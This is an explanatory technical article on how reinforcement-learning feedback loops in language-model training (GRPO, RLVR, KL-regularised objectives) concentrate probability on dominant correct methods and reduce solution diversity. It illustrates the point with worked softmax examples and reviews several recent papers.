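# Feedback Loops That Reinforce Dominant Outputs and Reduce Diversity in Learning Systems

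## Modes, diversity and when narrowing is a loss

Many learning systems train on reactions to their own outputs. A language model writes answers, a program grades them, and training adjusts the model based on the grades. A video site records clicks, but only on the videos its recommender showed people. Police forces have sent patrols where software predicted crime and then fed the patrols' reports back into the software. Here, a "feedback loop" is a cycle in which a system's outputs determine which signals it receives, and those signals shape its later outputs. Such a loop can make a system more accurate, but it can also lead the system to repeat its most common outputs until others that are just as good have almost vanished. Most of the recent experiments concern language models, and the basic terms come from that research.

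### One problem, two correct methods

A model asked to find the larger root of x² − 5x + 6 = 0 can factor the expression (method A), apply the quadratic formula (method B), or make a sign error and get the wrong answer (W). The model assigns each possible output a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. Logits of 0.92, 0.41 and 0 for A, B and W give probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. This distribution is the model's policy, and the model answers by sampling from it. Real language models apply softmax to one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, so the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This example treats A, B and W as single outputs to keep the arithmetic short.

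Reinforcement learning assigns each sampled output a number called the reward. If a checker gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, the policy earns 0.8 on average. An output's advantage is its reward minus that average, so A and B each have an advantage of +0.2 and W has an advantage of −0.8. A policy-gradient update makes sampled outputs more likely if their advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Li, 2025) gives the exact change in each logit. If the sampled output has probability p, its logit changes by the learning rate times (1 − p) times the advantage. Each other output's logit moves in the opposite direction, by the learning rate times its own probability times the same advantage.

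Suppose the draw is A and the learning rate is 1. A's logit rises by 0.10, B's falls by 0.06 and W's by 0.04, and the new probabilities are 0.538, 0.275 and 0.187. Method B was also correct, and its probability fell only because A was drawn. A later draw of B would raise B's logit and lower A's. However, *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2022) shows that the average change in a logit is proportional to its probability times its advantage, which favours the more common method.

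In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rewards come from a second model fitted to people's preferences between answers. Training can exploit that model's errors, so the objective in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model, often the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one. If training moved the probabilities in the running case to 0.80, 0.20 and 0, the divergence would be 0.29. With β at 0.1, the penalty would be about 0.03, compared with a gain of 0.2 in average reward.

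Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the preference model with an automatic check, such as comparing a final answer or running code. GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, samples a group of answers to each problem. In the form given by Fu, Lin and colleagues in *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), it subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If answers A and B earn a reward of 1 and answer W earns 0, a group of five As, three Bs and two Ws has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so each A and B receives +0.5 and each W receives −2. GRPO can also include a KL penalty, which implementations usually add directly to the training loss, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

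### Why correction need not steady the mix

The checker corrects accuracy, since wrong answers get negative advantages whenever they appear alongside right ones, but it has no target for the ratio of method A to method B. When all ten answers in a group are correct, the mean reward is 1 and every advantage is zero, whether the answers split five and five between the methods or nine and one. The reward therefore doesn't push the mix in either direction, whatever the current ratio.

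So the reward does not correct a drift in the mix, and sampling can amplify it. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) describes how a method with a small early lead appears more often among the model's answers, receives more reinforcement, and then appears even more often. The paper also argues that the all-or-nothing reward does not itself favour concentration, which arises from how the updates work. Once a method is rare, it is hard to recover, because a group of answers that doesn't include it cannot reinforce it. If B makes up 30 per cent of answers, a group of ten will miss it about 3 times in 100. At 3 per cent, the group will miss it about 74 times in 100.

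The term for the extreme outcome, mode collapse, comes from generative adversarial networks. In these, a generator trains against a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell generated samples from real ones. Like an answer checker, the discriminator scores each sample alone and gives no signal about missing modes, and *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016) attributes the collapse to this. But the discriminator keeps learning and comes to reject whatever the generator overproduces, so the generator can cycle from one mode to another, as the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes. A fixed answer checker, by contrast, keeps accepting a correct method however common it becomes.

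### Counting the ways to be right

A mode is a group of outputs that count as the same kind of answer and together have noticeable probability. Methods A and B are each a mode, however the model words them. Several metrics describe how a policy spreads its probability over its modes.

Entropy is the sum of −p ln p over all outputs. It is zero when one output is certain and highest when all are equally likely. The starting policy has an entropy of 1.03.

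Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. On a single problem with success rate P it equals 1 − (1 − P)^k, so pass@4 in the running case is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 0.998. Evaluators rarely know P, so they estimate pass@k. The standard method, used in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025), is to draw n answers, with n at least k, count the correct ones, and calculate the probability that a random subset of k contains at least one of them.

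The effective number of modes is calculated from correct outputs only. Among these, A has a share of 0.625 and B has 0.375. The entropy of those shares is 0.66, and its exponential is 1.94. The result can be read as a count, since two equally common methods give exactly 2 and a single method gives 1. d'Aliberti and colleagues prefer a related measure, the chance that two correct answers belong to different modes, which is 1 − (0.625² + 0.375²), or 0.47.

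Now let training change the starting policy in two different ways.

| Policy | A | B | W | Entropy | Pass@4 | Effective correct modes | Chance that two correct answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.03 | 0.998 | 1.94 | 0.47 |
| Errors removed | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.66 | 1.000 | 1.94 | 0.47 |
| Methods contracted | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.998 | 1.22 | 0.10 |

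The last two policies have the same entropy but narrowed in different ways. One no longer gives any wrong answers and has kept the balance between the methods, which is a desirable kind of narrowing. The other is as accurate as before, but B has dropped from 30 per cent to 4 per cent. Pass@4 does not detect this drop, because A alone is enough to pass.

Yu, Li and Wu (2026) show in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* that entropy splits exactly along this line. It is the sum of the uncertainty about success or failure, the success rate times the entropy among successes, and the failure rate times the entropy among failures. In the running case, these terms start at 0.50, 0.53 and 0, and the last is zero because there is only one way to be wrong. Removing the errors eliminates the first term, while contracting the methods leaves it unchanged and cuts the second to 0.16.

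On this basis they define correct-solution mode collapse as occurring when training concentrates the distribution over correct strategies onto a substantially smaller effective set and suppresses strategies that had non-negligible probability at the start. They measure it by retention, the effective number of modes after training divided by the number before. Retention is 100 per cent when training removes only the errors, and 63 per cent in the contracted policy. They call a finite fall "contraction", and "partial collapse" only if it passes a threshold fixed in advance. They reserve "harmful collapse" for contraction that comes with fewer problems solved over many attempts, or with worse results on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

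The definition also excludes two changes that resemble collapse. A model may settle on one wording for each method while keeping both methods. It may also stop using invalid reasoning that reaches right answers, even though a checker of final answers would have accepted it.

Because the measure considers only shares among correct answers, it can show a fall in diversity even when the less common method becomes more probable. Suppose the running case moves to 0.68, 0.32 and 0. Method B is now more probable than before, but its share of the correct answers has fallen from 37.5 to 32 per cent, and the effective number of modes from 1.94 to 1.87. The average number of distinct correct methods in four draws, however, rises from 1.70 to 1.78. d'Aliberti and colleagues reject such counts as measures of diversity because greater accuracy inflates them. They are right if the aim is to isolate how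 training changed the mix of correct answers. But someone who draws four answers hoping to see both methods is still better off than before, so "diversity loss" here means that the probability of a good mode has itself fallen.

Yu and colleagues used six RLVR algorithms to train two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on 8,000 problems. Every trained model with a reportable figure kept fewer effective modes than it started with, but the losses were mostly modest. The smaller model retained between 83.7 and 99.9 per cent of its effective modes, depending on the algorithm, and the larger retained between 85.9 and 96.2 per cent. They ran each algorithm once, for a single pass over the data.

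d'Aliberti and colleagues found starker concentration with ModeBench, a set of tasks built to have many valid solutions, such as colouring a graph, where a program identifies the solution as well as checking it. Training lowered the diversity of correct modes in 14 of 15 comparisons on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Seven leading commercial and open models, tested as they stood, all reached fewer than 1.5 effective modes on problems with up to 355 known solutions. On one set of 128 graph problems OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got all 1,024 answers right, but eight draws on a problem produced only 1.16 different colourings on average. That is concentration and not yet evidence of loss, since nobody outside the companies can compare those models with their own earlier states.

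### When the measures mislead

All of the above requires a way to decide which answers share a mode. ModeBench uses a program, and Yu and colleagues used a model's sorting, which people then audited. In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) instead group answers by how they respond to training. Two answers belong to one strategy if an update that makes either more likely also makes the other more likely, and if both respond alike to updates on other answers. On correct solutions to a standard set of mathematics problems, these groups matched recognisable methods well. Huang and colleagues also separate harmless pruning from harmful contraction by prompting the model to see whether it can still produce distinct strategies. A method that has become rare is a smaller loss if the model can still produce it on request.

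Training logs usually record token entropy, a much cruder measure of the average uncertainty about the next token. Fu and colleagues object that only a whole answer can be right or wrong, so a model can keep its token entropy high by varying tokens that lead to wrong answers. Entropy over whole answers has a related fault, because wrong answers vastly outnumber right ones and most of the possible spread is therefore among wrong answers. Their own measure, effective entropy, sums −p ln p over correct answers only. In the running example, even this falls from 0.71 to 0.66 when only errors are removed because, as they acknowledge, it combines the total probability of correct answers with how that probability is spread among them.

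Even when every answer is correct, entropy can rise while a method nearly disappears, because entropy also measures variety in wording. Suppose methods A and B have probabilities 0.625 and 0.375, with four equally likely phrasings each. The choice of method contributes 0.66 to the entropy and the choice of phrasing 1.39, for a total of 2.05. If the methods' probabilities shift to 0.95 and 0.05 while the phrasings increase to sixteen each, the total becomes 0.20 + 2.77, or 2.97. Entropy has risen by almost half, even though B is now rare. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, constructs a case in which token entropy rises from 6.85 to 7.27 while the entropy over strategies falls from 2.77 to 2.14, or from about 16 effective strategies to about 8.5. This constructed example proves that the two quantities can move in opposite directions, but it doesn't show how often they do.

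In real training runs, however, the level of entropy alone does not prove whether training is going well. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) reports experiments in which the collapse of reward coincided with a sharp increase in policy entropy. In the comparison by Yu and colleagues, one algorithm drove token entropy close to zero early on, but the two models trained with it still solved 61 and 71 per cent of a standard set of mathematics problems.

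Measures of wording fail in a similar way. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked annotators whether pairs of correct solutions used the same approach, meaning the same mathematical tools, set-up and point of view. Common text-distance measures rated lightly reworded pairs with the same approach as further apart than pairs with different approaches. The researchers then used a language model to sort trained models' solutions by approach; it agreed with the human labels 85 per cent of the time. After GRPO, a 3-billion-parameter model's pass@32 rose from 60.3 to 64.4 per cent, while the number of distinct approaches in sixteen correct solutions fell from 2.30 to 1.79. It is disputed whether pass@k can show the harm from such narrowing. A variant that also rewarded varied text maintained its textual variety score but ended with even fewer approaches,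 1.52. About four fifths of its late gain in textual variety came from solutions that shared an approach. Another variant that rewarded varied equations instead ended at 1.88, slightly above plain GRPO but well below the untrained model.

In open-ended writing, separate models may also be coming to resemble one another, which is different from one model repeating itself. Most studies compare texts by embedding similarity, a single score for closeness in overall meaning. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared 18 models on 25 measures. They scored each measure on a scale where 1 means that answers from different models are as close as two answers from the same model, and 0 means that they are as far apart as random pairs of answers. Embedding similarity scored 0.905, but one common measure of overlap in wording scored 0.341, and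 how models open and close a reply scored 0.115 and 0.101. The models gave similar content in different forms. Human raters cared about both content and form, and embedding similarity had no significant correlation with their judgements of form.

Qiu and colleagues compared fifteen openly available models from five families, released between 2024 and 2026. Over time, answers from the same model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while answers from different models became less alike on 14 of 21. Measured by embeddings alone, different models moved 10 per cent closer together, but a sentence-by-sentence comparison of content put them 9.6 per cent further apart. The researchers could not hold model size or architecture constant across the releases, so the growing similarity within models cannot be attributed to reinforcement learning or any other single cause.

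## How rewarding successes favours the commoner one

Rewarding a correct answer that uses method A makes method B less likely, even when B is also correct, and rewarding B does the reverse. These effects would cancel if both methods were sampled equally often, but they don't when one is more common. We can calculate the imbalance exactly from the softmax function.

### The ratio law

If output i has probability p_i and advantage a_i, and the learning rate is 1, then the average change in i's logit over all possible draws is p_i a_i minus p_i times the average advantage. The average advantage is zero by definition, so an output's logit moves, on average, by its probability times its advantage.

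The logarithm of the ratio p_i/p_j is the difference between the two logits, because both probabilities have the same denominator. It therefore changes at the rate p_i a_i − p_j a_j. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) prove this in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* for gradient flow, the idealised case in which steps are tiny and the randomness of sampling averages out. If i and j earn the same reward, they have the same advantage a, and the rate is a(p_i − p_j). When both do better than the policy's average, a is positive and the more common output becomes even more probable relative to the other. When both do worse than average, a is negative and the more common output becomes less probable relative to the other.

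Suppose a model produces a correct output A with probability 0.5, a correct output B with probability 0.2 and a wrong output C with probability 0.3. If correct outputs earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones earn 0, the average reward is 0.7, so A and B each have an advantage of 0.3 and C has an advantage of −0.7. The logits of A, B and C initially change at rates of 0.15, 0.06 and −0.21.

Two constants can be used to follow this policy without a simulation. Let x_i be the exponential of logit i, so that each probability is x_i/Z, where Z is the sum of the x's. The three rates above always add up to zero, so the sum of the logits never changes, and neither does the product of the three x's. The second constant comes from *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026), which shows that 1/x_i changes at the rate −a_i/Z, which depends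 on x_i only through Z. The reciprocals for A and B therefore fall at the same rate, and 1/x_B − 1/x_A stays fixed.

If the x's start equal to the probabilities, the difference is 5 − 2 = 3 and the product is 0.03. Later, x values of 3, 0.3 and 1/30 give the same difference and product, and dividing them by their total gives probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. By the time the error has almost gone, the ratio of A's probability to B's has grown from 2.5 to 10. The table shows how the policy continues to change, with time measured as the learning rate times the number of updates.

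| Time | A | B | C | A to B | Growth rate of the log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 2.5 | 0.090 |
| 7 | 0.730 | 0.182 | 0.088 | 4 | 0.048 |
| 59 | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 10 | 0.008 |
| about 5,100 | 0.989 | 0.011 | 0.0001 | 91 | 0.0001 |

B first rises to about 0.205, because C loses probability faster than A gains it, and then declines. The pull towards the leader is present throughout, even while both correct outputs are gaining. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues similarly that every RLVR update to a language model has this sharpening bias, so the bias alone cannot explain when an update still expands what the model can solve.

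Barzdukas and colleagues prove that every output with less than the best reward vanishes, and that any initial lead among the best outputs keeps growing. They leave open whether the best outputs that start behind keep some probability in the limit. In this example, B keeps none. Since 1/x_B always exceeds 1/x_A by 3, x_B stays below one third. Meanwhile x_C shrinks towards zero and the product stays at 0.03, so x_A must grow without bound, and B's share goes to zero. The same reasoning works for any number of outputs, provided that one of the best starts ahead of the other best outputs and at least one output has a lower reward.

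Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, reach the same result in a simplified model of GRPO, which treats training as a choice among a few recurring ways of reasoning. The correct one with the highest starting probability eventually ends up with all the probability, unless the starting probabilities are tied. GRPO's division by the standard deviation does not change this, because on a single problem it multiplies every advantage by the same factor. In expectation, the policy passes through the same mixes at a different speed. An unreliable checker also changes only the speed, as long as it passes correct answers more often than wrong ones. If it passes both equally often, the probabilities do not change systematically. An output that starts with zero probability stays at zero, because the update rule only multiplies existing probabilities.

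### The same reward under another update rule

The frequency factor in the ratio law arises because ordinary gradient ascent measures a step by how far the logits move. The natural gradient instead measures it by how far the output distribution moves. For a softmax policy, this cancels the factor p_i, so each logit rises at a rate equal to its reward, and each probability changes at the rate p_i a_i. Evolutionary game theorists call this the replicator equation, in which a type grows in proportion to how far its fitness exceeds the population's average.

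Under this rule, the log-ratio of two outputs changes at a rate equal to the difference in their rewards. A and B have equal rewards, so their ratio stays constant. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) gives an equivalent update in discrete steps, which multiplies each probability by the exponential of its output's value and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. One step changes the probabilities of A, B and C from 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 to about 0.617, 0.247 and 0.136. When C reaches 0.01, A and B have both risen, to 0.707 and 0.283, and their ratio is still 2.5 to 1.

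Real language models follow neither rule exactly. Their training adjusts millions or billions of shared parameters, and an answer almost never recurs word for word. Liu models RLVR with the natural-gradient form, in which a strategy's weight is its starting weight times exp(training time × average success). In Liu's calculations, a version with GRPO's group normalisation stayed very close to this form, but that result does not show that ordinary gradient steps on a network cancel the frequency factor, because the comparison concerns only the normalisation.

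Something much like the softmax law may apply to whole methods as well as to single outputs. In the analysis by Huang and colleagues, the change in an answer's log-probability is a sum over the answers the policy might draw. Each term is the drawn answer's probability, times its advantage, times a coupling that measures how far an update on one answer carries over to the other. They use this coupling to sort answers into strategies, and it was much more positive between solutions by the same method than between solutions by different methods. Answers that share a method therefore raise one another's probability, and a method that accounts for more of the draws contributes more of these increases. Extending the law to whole methods depends, however, on how evenly the coupling is spread.

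Barzdukas and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to testing this on a language model. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to imitate a mixture of three characters. The first answered questions labelled with the year 2024 and refused later ones, the second answered questions up to 2025, and the third up to 2026. They made up 80, 15 and 5 per cent of the training examples, respectively. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled 2025, on which the second and third characters do equally well, though the second starts out three times as common.

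The model improved on 2025 questions but still did poorly on those labelled 2026, as expected if the more common character had displaced the rarer one. But the researchers scored only the model's single most probable output, so it would also have done poorly if the ratio had stayed at three to one. The result is therefore consistent with both update rules. Further training on 2026 questions improved performance on them, so training could still bring out the rarer character. It did not improve performance on questions labelled 2027, which no character in the mixture had ever answered.

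### What finite samples add

Gradient flow preserves an exact tie, because the rate a(p_i − p_j) is zero when the probabilities are equal, but sampling breaks it. Suppose methods A and B are equally likely and a group of nine answers contains eight correct ones and one error. The correct answers split four and four only 27 per cent of the time. Otherwise, one method gets more reinforcement than the other, and later updates tend to extend its lead. Noise alone would not have this effect, since an unbiased sampled version of the natural gradient would also make the log-ratio fluctuate but would not favour either direction.

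Sampling also gives almost no support to a method whose probability p is far below 1/K, because a group of K answers has only about a Kp chance of including it. With eight answers per group, a method with a probability of 0.1 per cent appears in about one group in 125. When the method is absent, its logit doesn't change, because the advantages in a GRPO group add up to zero. Its probability still falls if the total weight of the sampled outputs grows, as it normally does once correct answers dominate.

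At this stage, the rare method can recover in principle, but it is unlikely to do so within a training run of ordinary length. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, call the loss irreversible, which slightly overstates it. If the model happens to sample the rare method, that method still gets full credit, provided the same group contains a wrong answer to compare it with. But wrong answers are also becoming scarce. With C at 0.01, about 92 per cent of groups of eight contain none, and those groups reinforce no method, rare or common.

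Lochab and colleagues built a policy with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct, so that they could read off every probability exactly throughout training. They trained it with GRPO for 300 steps, using three starting ratios among the correct outputs and repeating each run with five random seeds.

| Starting ratio of the correct outputs | Winner | Final entropy among correct outputs, as a share of its maximum |
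|---|---|---|
| 4 : 2 : 1 | The initial favourite in all five runs | about 16% |
| 1.5 : 1.2 : 1 | The initial favourite in all five runs | about 32% |
| 1 : 1 : 1 | One output in three runs, each of the others in one | not stated, but every run collapsed |

The effective number of modes fell from 2.6 to about 1.2 with the most skewed start, and from almost 3 to about 1.4 with the mildly skewed one. The probability of a correct answer stayed high in all cases. The even start is the most informative, because only early luck determined which mode came to dominate. The researchers compare this to urn models, in which each draw adds more balls of the colour drawn.

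The experiment is very clean evidence for the mechanism, but much weaker evidence of how severe the loss will be in practice. This policy received 300 consecutive updates on what amounts to one problem, whereas Yu and colleagues trained their language models on each problem only once, and the losses were mostly modest. The comparison isn't exact, because what a language model learns from one problem affects how it answers others, but a slow feedback loop has less time to act in a short run.

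### Is collapse inevitable?

Sinha and colleagues argue that maximising expected reward inherently leads to collapse, whatever the exploration strategy, regularisation or optimiser. They consider a softmax policy over outcomes in a task that gives a reward only at the end, based only on the outcome reached. They define an outcome's update signal as its probability times its advantage, and build their argument from the ratio law.

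They start by observing that one outcome will generally have the largest signal at any moment, because exact ties are unstable. This is true while rewards differ. But if every outcome with nonzero probability earns the same reward, all the signals are zero and gradient flow preserves the existing mix.

If one outcome leads, its log-ratio to every other outcome must be rising, but not necessarily at a constant rate, because the law gives only the rate at one moment. In the A, B, C example, the rate falls from 0.090 to 0.008 by the time C reaches 0.01. The ratio eventually grows roughly as the square root of training time, so doubling A's lead takes about four times as much training. The rise in the log-ratio has been described as linear, but that would make the ratio grow exponentially.

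A leader's advantage falls as its probability grows, because advantage is measured against the policy's average reward and the leader's own success raises that average. The claim that its signal strengthens with probability even at a constant advantage therefore describes a case that can't occur. A's signal falls from 0.15 at the start to 0.064 at time 7 and 0.009 at time 59. The loop is still real, because a larger share brings a larger part of the remaining reinforcement, but the total reinforcement shrinks as the errors disappear.

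From this they conclude that there is a point of no return and that the starting signals determine the winner, which is wrong when rewards are unequal. Suppose a mediocre outcome with reward 0.8 has probability 0.60, the best outcome with reward 1 has 0.05, and a worthless one has 0.35. The average reward is 0.53. The mediocre outcome's signal is 0.162 and the best outcome's is only 0.024, so the mediocre one pulls ahead at first. But by the theorem of Barzdukas and colleagues, the best outcome eventually takes over under gradient flow. In a real run, finite sampling might well lose the best outcome before then, but that would be a failure to sample it, the kind of explanation Sinha and colleagues say is not needed.

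For equally good outcomes, their conclusion does hold under gradient flow, as long as a worse outcome remains to learn from. It holds because the gap between the reciprocals is fixed, not because the pull keeps getting stronger.

The paper's abstract states a different law from its theorem. According to the abstract, the log-ratio of two outcomes evolves linearly in their reward difference, which is the natural-gradient result. Under that law, two outcomes with equal rewards would keep the same ratio forever, and the collapse that the paper sets out to explain would not occur between them. The theorem's extra factors of probability produce the collapse. The claim of independence from the optimiser fails for the same reason, since the natural gradient optimises the same objective but leaves the ratio of A to B unchanged.

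The ratio law also depends on regularisation. Sinha and colleagues say that it survives entropy bonuses and KL penalties "as long as the objective remains expected return", but adding either term changes the objective. With an entropy bonus of coefficient τ, the best policy gives each output a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward divided by τ. At τ = 0.2, the best policy in the running example gives the two correct outputs, A and B, probabilities of 0.498 each and C 0.003, whatever their starting probabilities. A KL penalty also changes the optimum, in a way that depends on the reference model. Elsewhere in the paper, Sinha and colleagues are more measured. They write that such terms oppose the collapse and soften its effects, and their summary of claims says that probability-weighted updates "contribute to" it.

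Their experiments give more support to that weaker version. In one, a policy moves through a grid towards two end points with identical rewards, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. GRPO found both early in training, so a failure to discover the alternative was not the reason that nearly all its samples ended up at the end point with more paths. This happened despite an entropy bonus, although the bonus itself favoured that end point, by five to one if it favoured all paths equally. That ratio would still leave about 17 per cent of samples at the other end point, which suggests that something else, such as the frequency factor, also contributed.

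### Objective or dynamics

Lochab and colleagues instead attribute the collapse to the training dynamics. Like d'Aliberti and colleagues, they hold that the all-or-nothing reward does not itself favour concentration, because every policy that is always correct scores 1, whether it gives one answer or many.

The comparison between update rules supports this account, because replacing the softmax gradient with the natural gradient while keeping the same objective removes the drift between A and B. Sinha and colleagues are right that the feedback can arise without poor exploration or sampling noise, but their case requires a particular update rule as well as the objective. The two groups differ less in practice than their diagnoses suggest, since both alter the training signal. One divides rewards by an outcome's frequency, and the other adds a penalty for uneven probabilities among correct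 answers.

Lochab and colleagues also overstate how quickly the answers diverge. In their formula, the expected gain in the log-ratio is proportional to the correct answers' advantage times the gap in probability, and they infer that the divergence accelerates as the gap widens. But GRPO's normalised advantage for a correct answer is the square root of the odds of being wrong, so it falls as accuracy rises. In the running example, the gap between A and B grows from 0.30 to 0.81 while the advantage drops from 0.65 to 0.10. Their product falls from about 0.20 to 0.08, so normalisation slows the rarer answer's fading but does not prevent it.

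They also treat an entropy bonus as a way to choose among the correct policies, and wrongly state that a small enough bonus leaves wrong outputs with a probability of exactly zero. Under the formula for the best policy, each wrong output keeps e^(−1/τ) times the probability of a correct one, which is tiny for small τ but never zero. This hardly matters when there are few wrong outputs, but a language model can produce far more wrong outputs than correct ones. In their 20-output policy, stronger bonuses kept the correct outputs diverse but steadily moved probability onto the wrong ones, because a bonus on the whole distribution rewards variety among wrong outputs as much as among correct ones.

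This assumes that A and B are equally good, but over a whole training set they may not be. Because a language model uses the same methods on many problems, an update on one problem changes a method's chances on others. In Liu's model, how those chances change depends on the method's average success across all the problems. Suppose two methods are both certain to solve the problem at hand, but over the training set one succeeds 60 per cent of the time and the other 55 per cent. Even under the natural gradient, the ratio of the first method's probability to the second's grows by a factor of e^(0.05t), which is about 12 by time 50. To someone checking only that problem, this would look like the loss of an equally good alternative.

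Huang and colleagues use differences of this kind to prove a much stronger theorem. Under GRPO and two related algorithms, DAPO and GSPO, nearly all the probability on a problem moves to a single strategy within a limited number of steps, with high probability. The proof relies on distinct strategies almost surely having different "effective fitness", a quantity that includes spillover from other problems. A correct but specialised method can therefore lose probability because updates on other problems favour more widely used methods.

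The theorem holds even if no strategy starts ahead, but it assumes that advantages stay nearly constant while the mix of strategies shifts. That condition is hard to meet, and in the A, B, C example A's advantage falls thirtyfold, from 0.3 to 0.01, while A's probability less than doubles. Differences in fitness across problems are a plausible source of concentration alongside the frequency factor, but none of these analyses measures how much each contributes in a real training run.

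## Which distribution the objective asks for

The objective determines where training would end if it could run to completion, and the update rule determines how it gets there. With an all-or-nothing reward alone, many policies tie for best, but adding a KL penalty leaves exactly one. That policy has a simple formula, which we can use to work out when the best policy itself has low diversity.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

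Let π(y) be the policy's probability of an output y, ref(y) the reference model's probability and R(y) the reward. The objective is then the average, over the policy's outputs, of R(y) − β ln(π(y)/ref(y)). To find the policy that maximises it, define a second distribution G:

G(y) = ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives R(y) = β ln(G(y)/ref(y)) + β ln Z. If we substitute this into the objective, the reference probabilities cancel, leaving β ln Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from G. The policy affects only the divergence, which is zero when π equals G and positive otherwise, so G is the only optimum.

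GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) build on this result in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. Because training with a KL penalty amounts to matching a target distribution, they study the shape of that target.

In the first running example, the reference probabilities are 0.50 and 0.30 for the correct methods A and B, and 0.20 for the error W. At β = 1, the optimal probabilities of A, B and W are 0.57, 0.34 and 0.08. At β = 0.1, they are 0.625 for A and 0.375 for B, with about one error in 88,000 answers. This is practically the policy that makes no errors and keeps the original ratio of A to B.

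The constant Z cancels when we compare two outputs. The ratio of their probabilities under G is their ratio under the reference model times the exponential of their difference in reward divided by β. If the rewards are equal, that exponential is 1 and β has no effect on the ratio. Two correct answers with a 9 to 1 ratio under the reference model keep that ratio under G whether β is 1 or 0.001. GX-Chen and colleagues checked this on a toy policy with 100 possible outputs. The reference model made one correct output 15 times as likely as another. The policy started uniform but ended with the same 15-fold ratio.

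Weakening the penalty therefore doesn't change the ratio between the optimal probabilities of two equally good answers, so the rarer one stays just as rare relative to the other. Both become more probable as errors disappear.

An entropy bonus changes the ratio between equally rewarded outputs. GX-Chen and colleagues show that when a bonus with coefficient η is used alongside the penalty, the optimum raises each reference probability to the power β/(β + η) and divides the reward by β + η instead of β. If η equals β, a ratio of 9 to 1 becomes 3 to 1. But wrong outputs also keep more probability, because the reward counts for half as much.

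### Small differences in reward

Unequal rewards have a much larger effect. Suppose the reference model gives two outputs the same probability and one earns 0.1 more than the other. At β = 0.1, the optimum makes the better one 2.7 times as likely. At β = 0.01 the factor is about 22,000, and at β = 0.001 it is more than 10⁴³. The last value is realistic, since DeepSeek-R1, a well-known reasoning model, used it (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *ARMOR*).

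Whether this concentration is a loss depends on what the 0.1 gap reflects. If one answer is better, the optimum should favor it, though perhaps not by that much. A pass-or-fail check gives all correct answers to the same problem the same score, but a preference model gives almost every answer a different score, and a gap of 0.1 may reflect only error or a bias toward typical wording.

Noise within a mode also matters, because the exponential raises the weight of high-scoring answers more than it lowers the weight of low-scoring ones. For example, two equally common modes have the same average reward if every answer in the first scores 0.5, while half the answers in the second score 0.4 and half score 0.6. At β = 0.1, the optimum makes the second mode about 1.5 times as likely as the first. At β = 0.01, the second mode is about 11,000 times as likely, and nearly all of its probability is on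 the answers that scored 0.6.

When the better of two outputs starts out rarer, the optimum gives both the same probability only when β equals the difference in their rewards divided by the difference in their log reference probabilities. In a toy example by GX-Chen and colleagues, a common output had a reward of 0.75 and one about 6.7 times rarer had a reward of 1.0, so the two are equally likely at β ≈ 0.13. The trained policy switched from favoring the common output to favoring the rare one between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. By the ratio formula, the common output is 1.3 times as likely as the rare one at β = 0.15, while the rare one is 1.8 times as likely at β = 0.10 and about ten billion times as likely at β = 0.01. The choice of β therefore determines whether the optimum favors the better output or the more common one, and it preserves both only in a limited range.

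### When entropy rises first

In that example, the distribution becomes more even before it becomes narrow. Liu gives a general rule for this. Let t be the weight on the reward, which is 1/β at the optimum. As t grows, entropy changes at the rate

−Cov(R, ln ref) − t × Var(R)

where the covariance and variance are over the current distribution. The second term is zero at the start and can only lower entropy afterwards. So entropy rises at first only if the covariance is negative, which means that the better outputs tend to start out rarer.

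Suppose a better mode starts with a probability of 10 per cent and a worse one with 90 per cent, and their rewards differ by 1. The odds of the better mode are e^t/9, so the two modes are equally likely when t is ln 9, or about 2.2.

| Reward gap divided by β | Probability of the better mode | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.33 |
| 1 | 23% | 0.54 |
| 2.2 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 4.4 | 90% | 0.33 |
| 10 | 99.96% | 0.004 |

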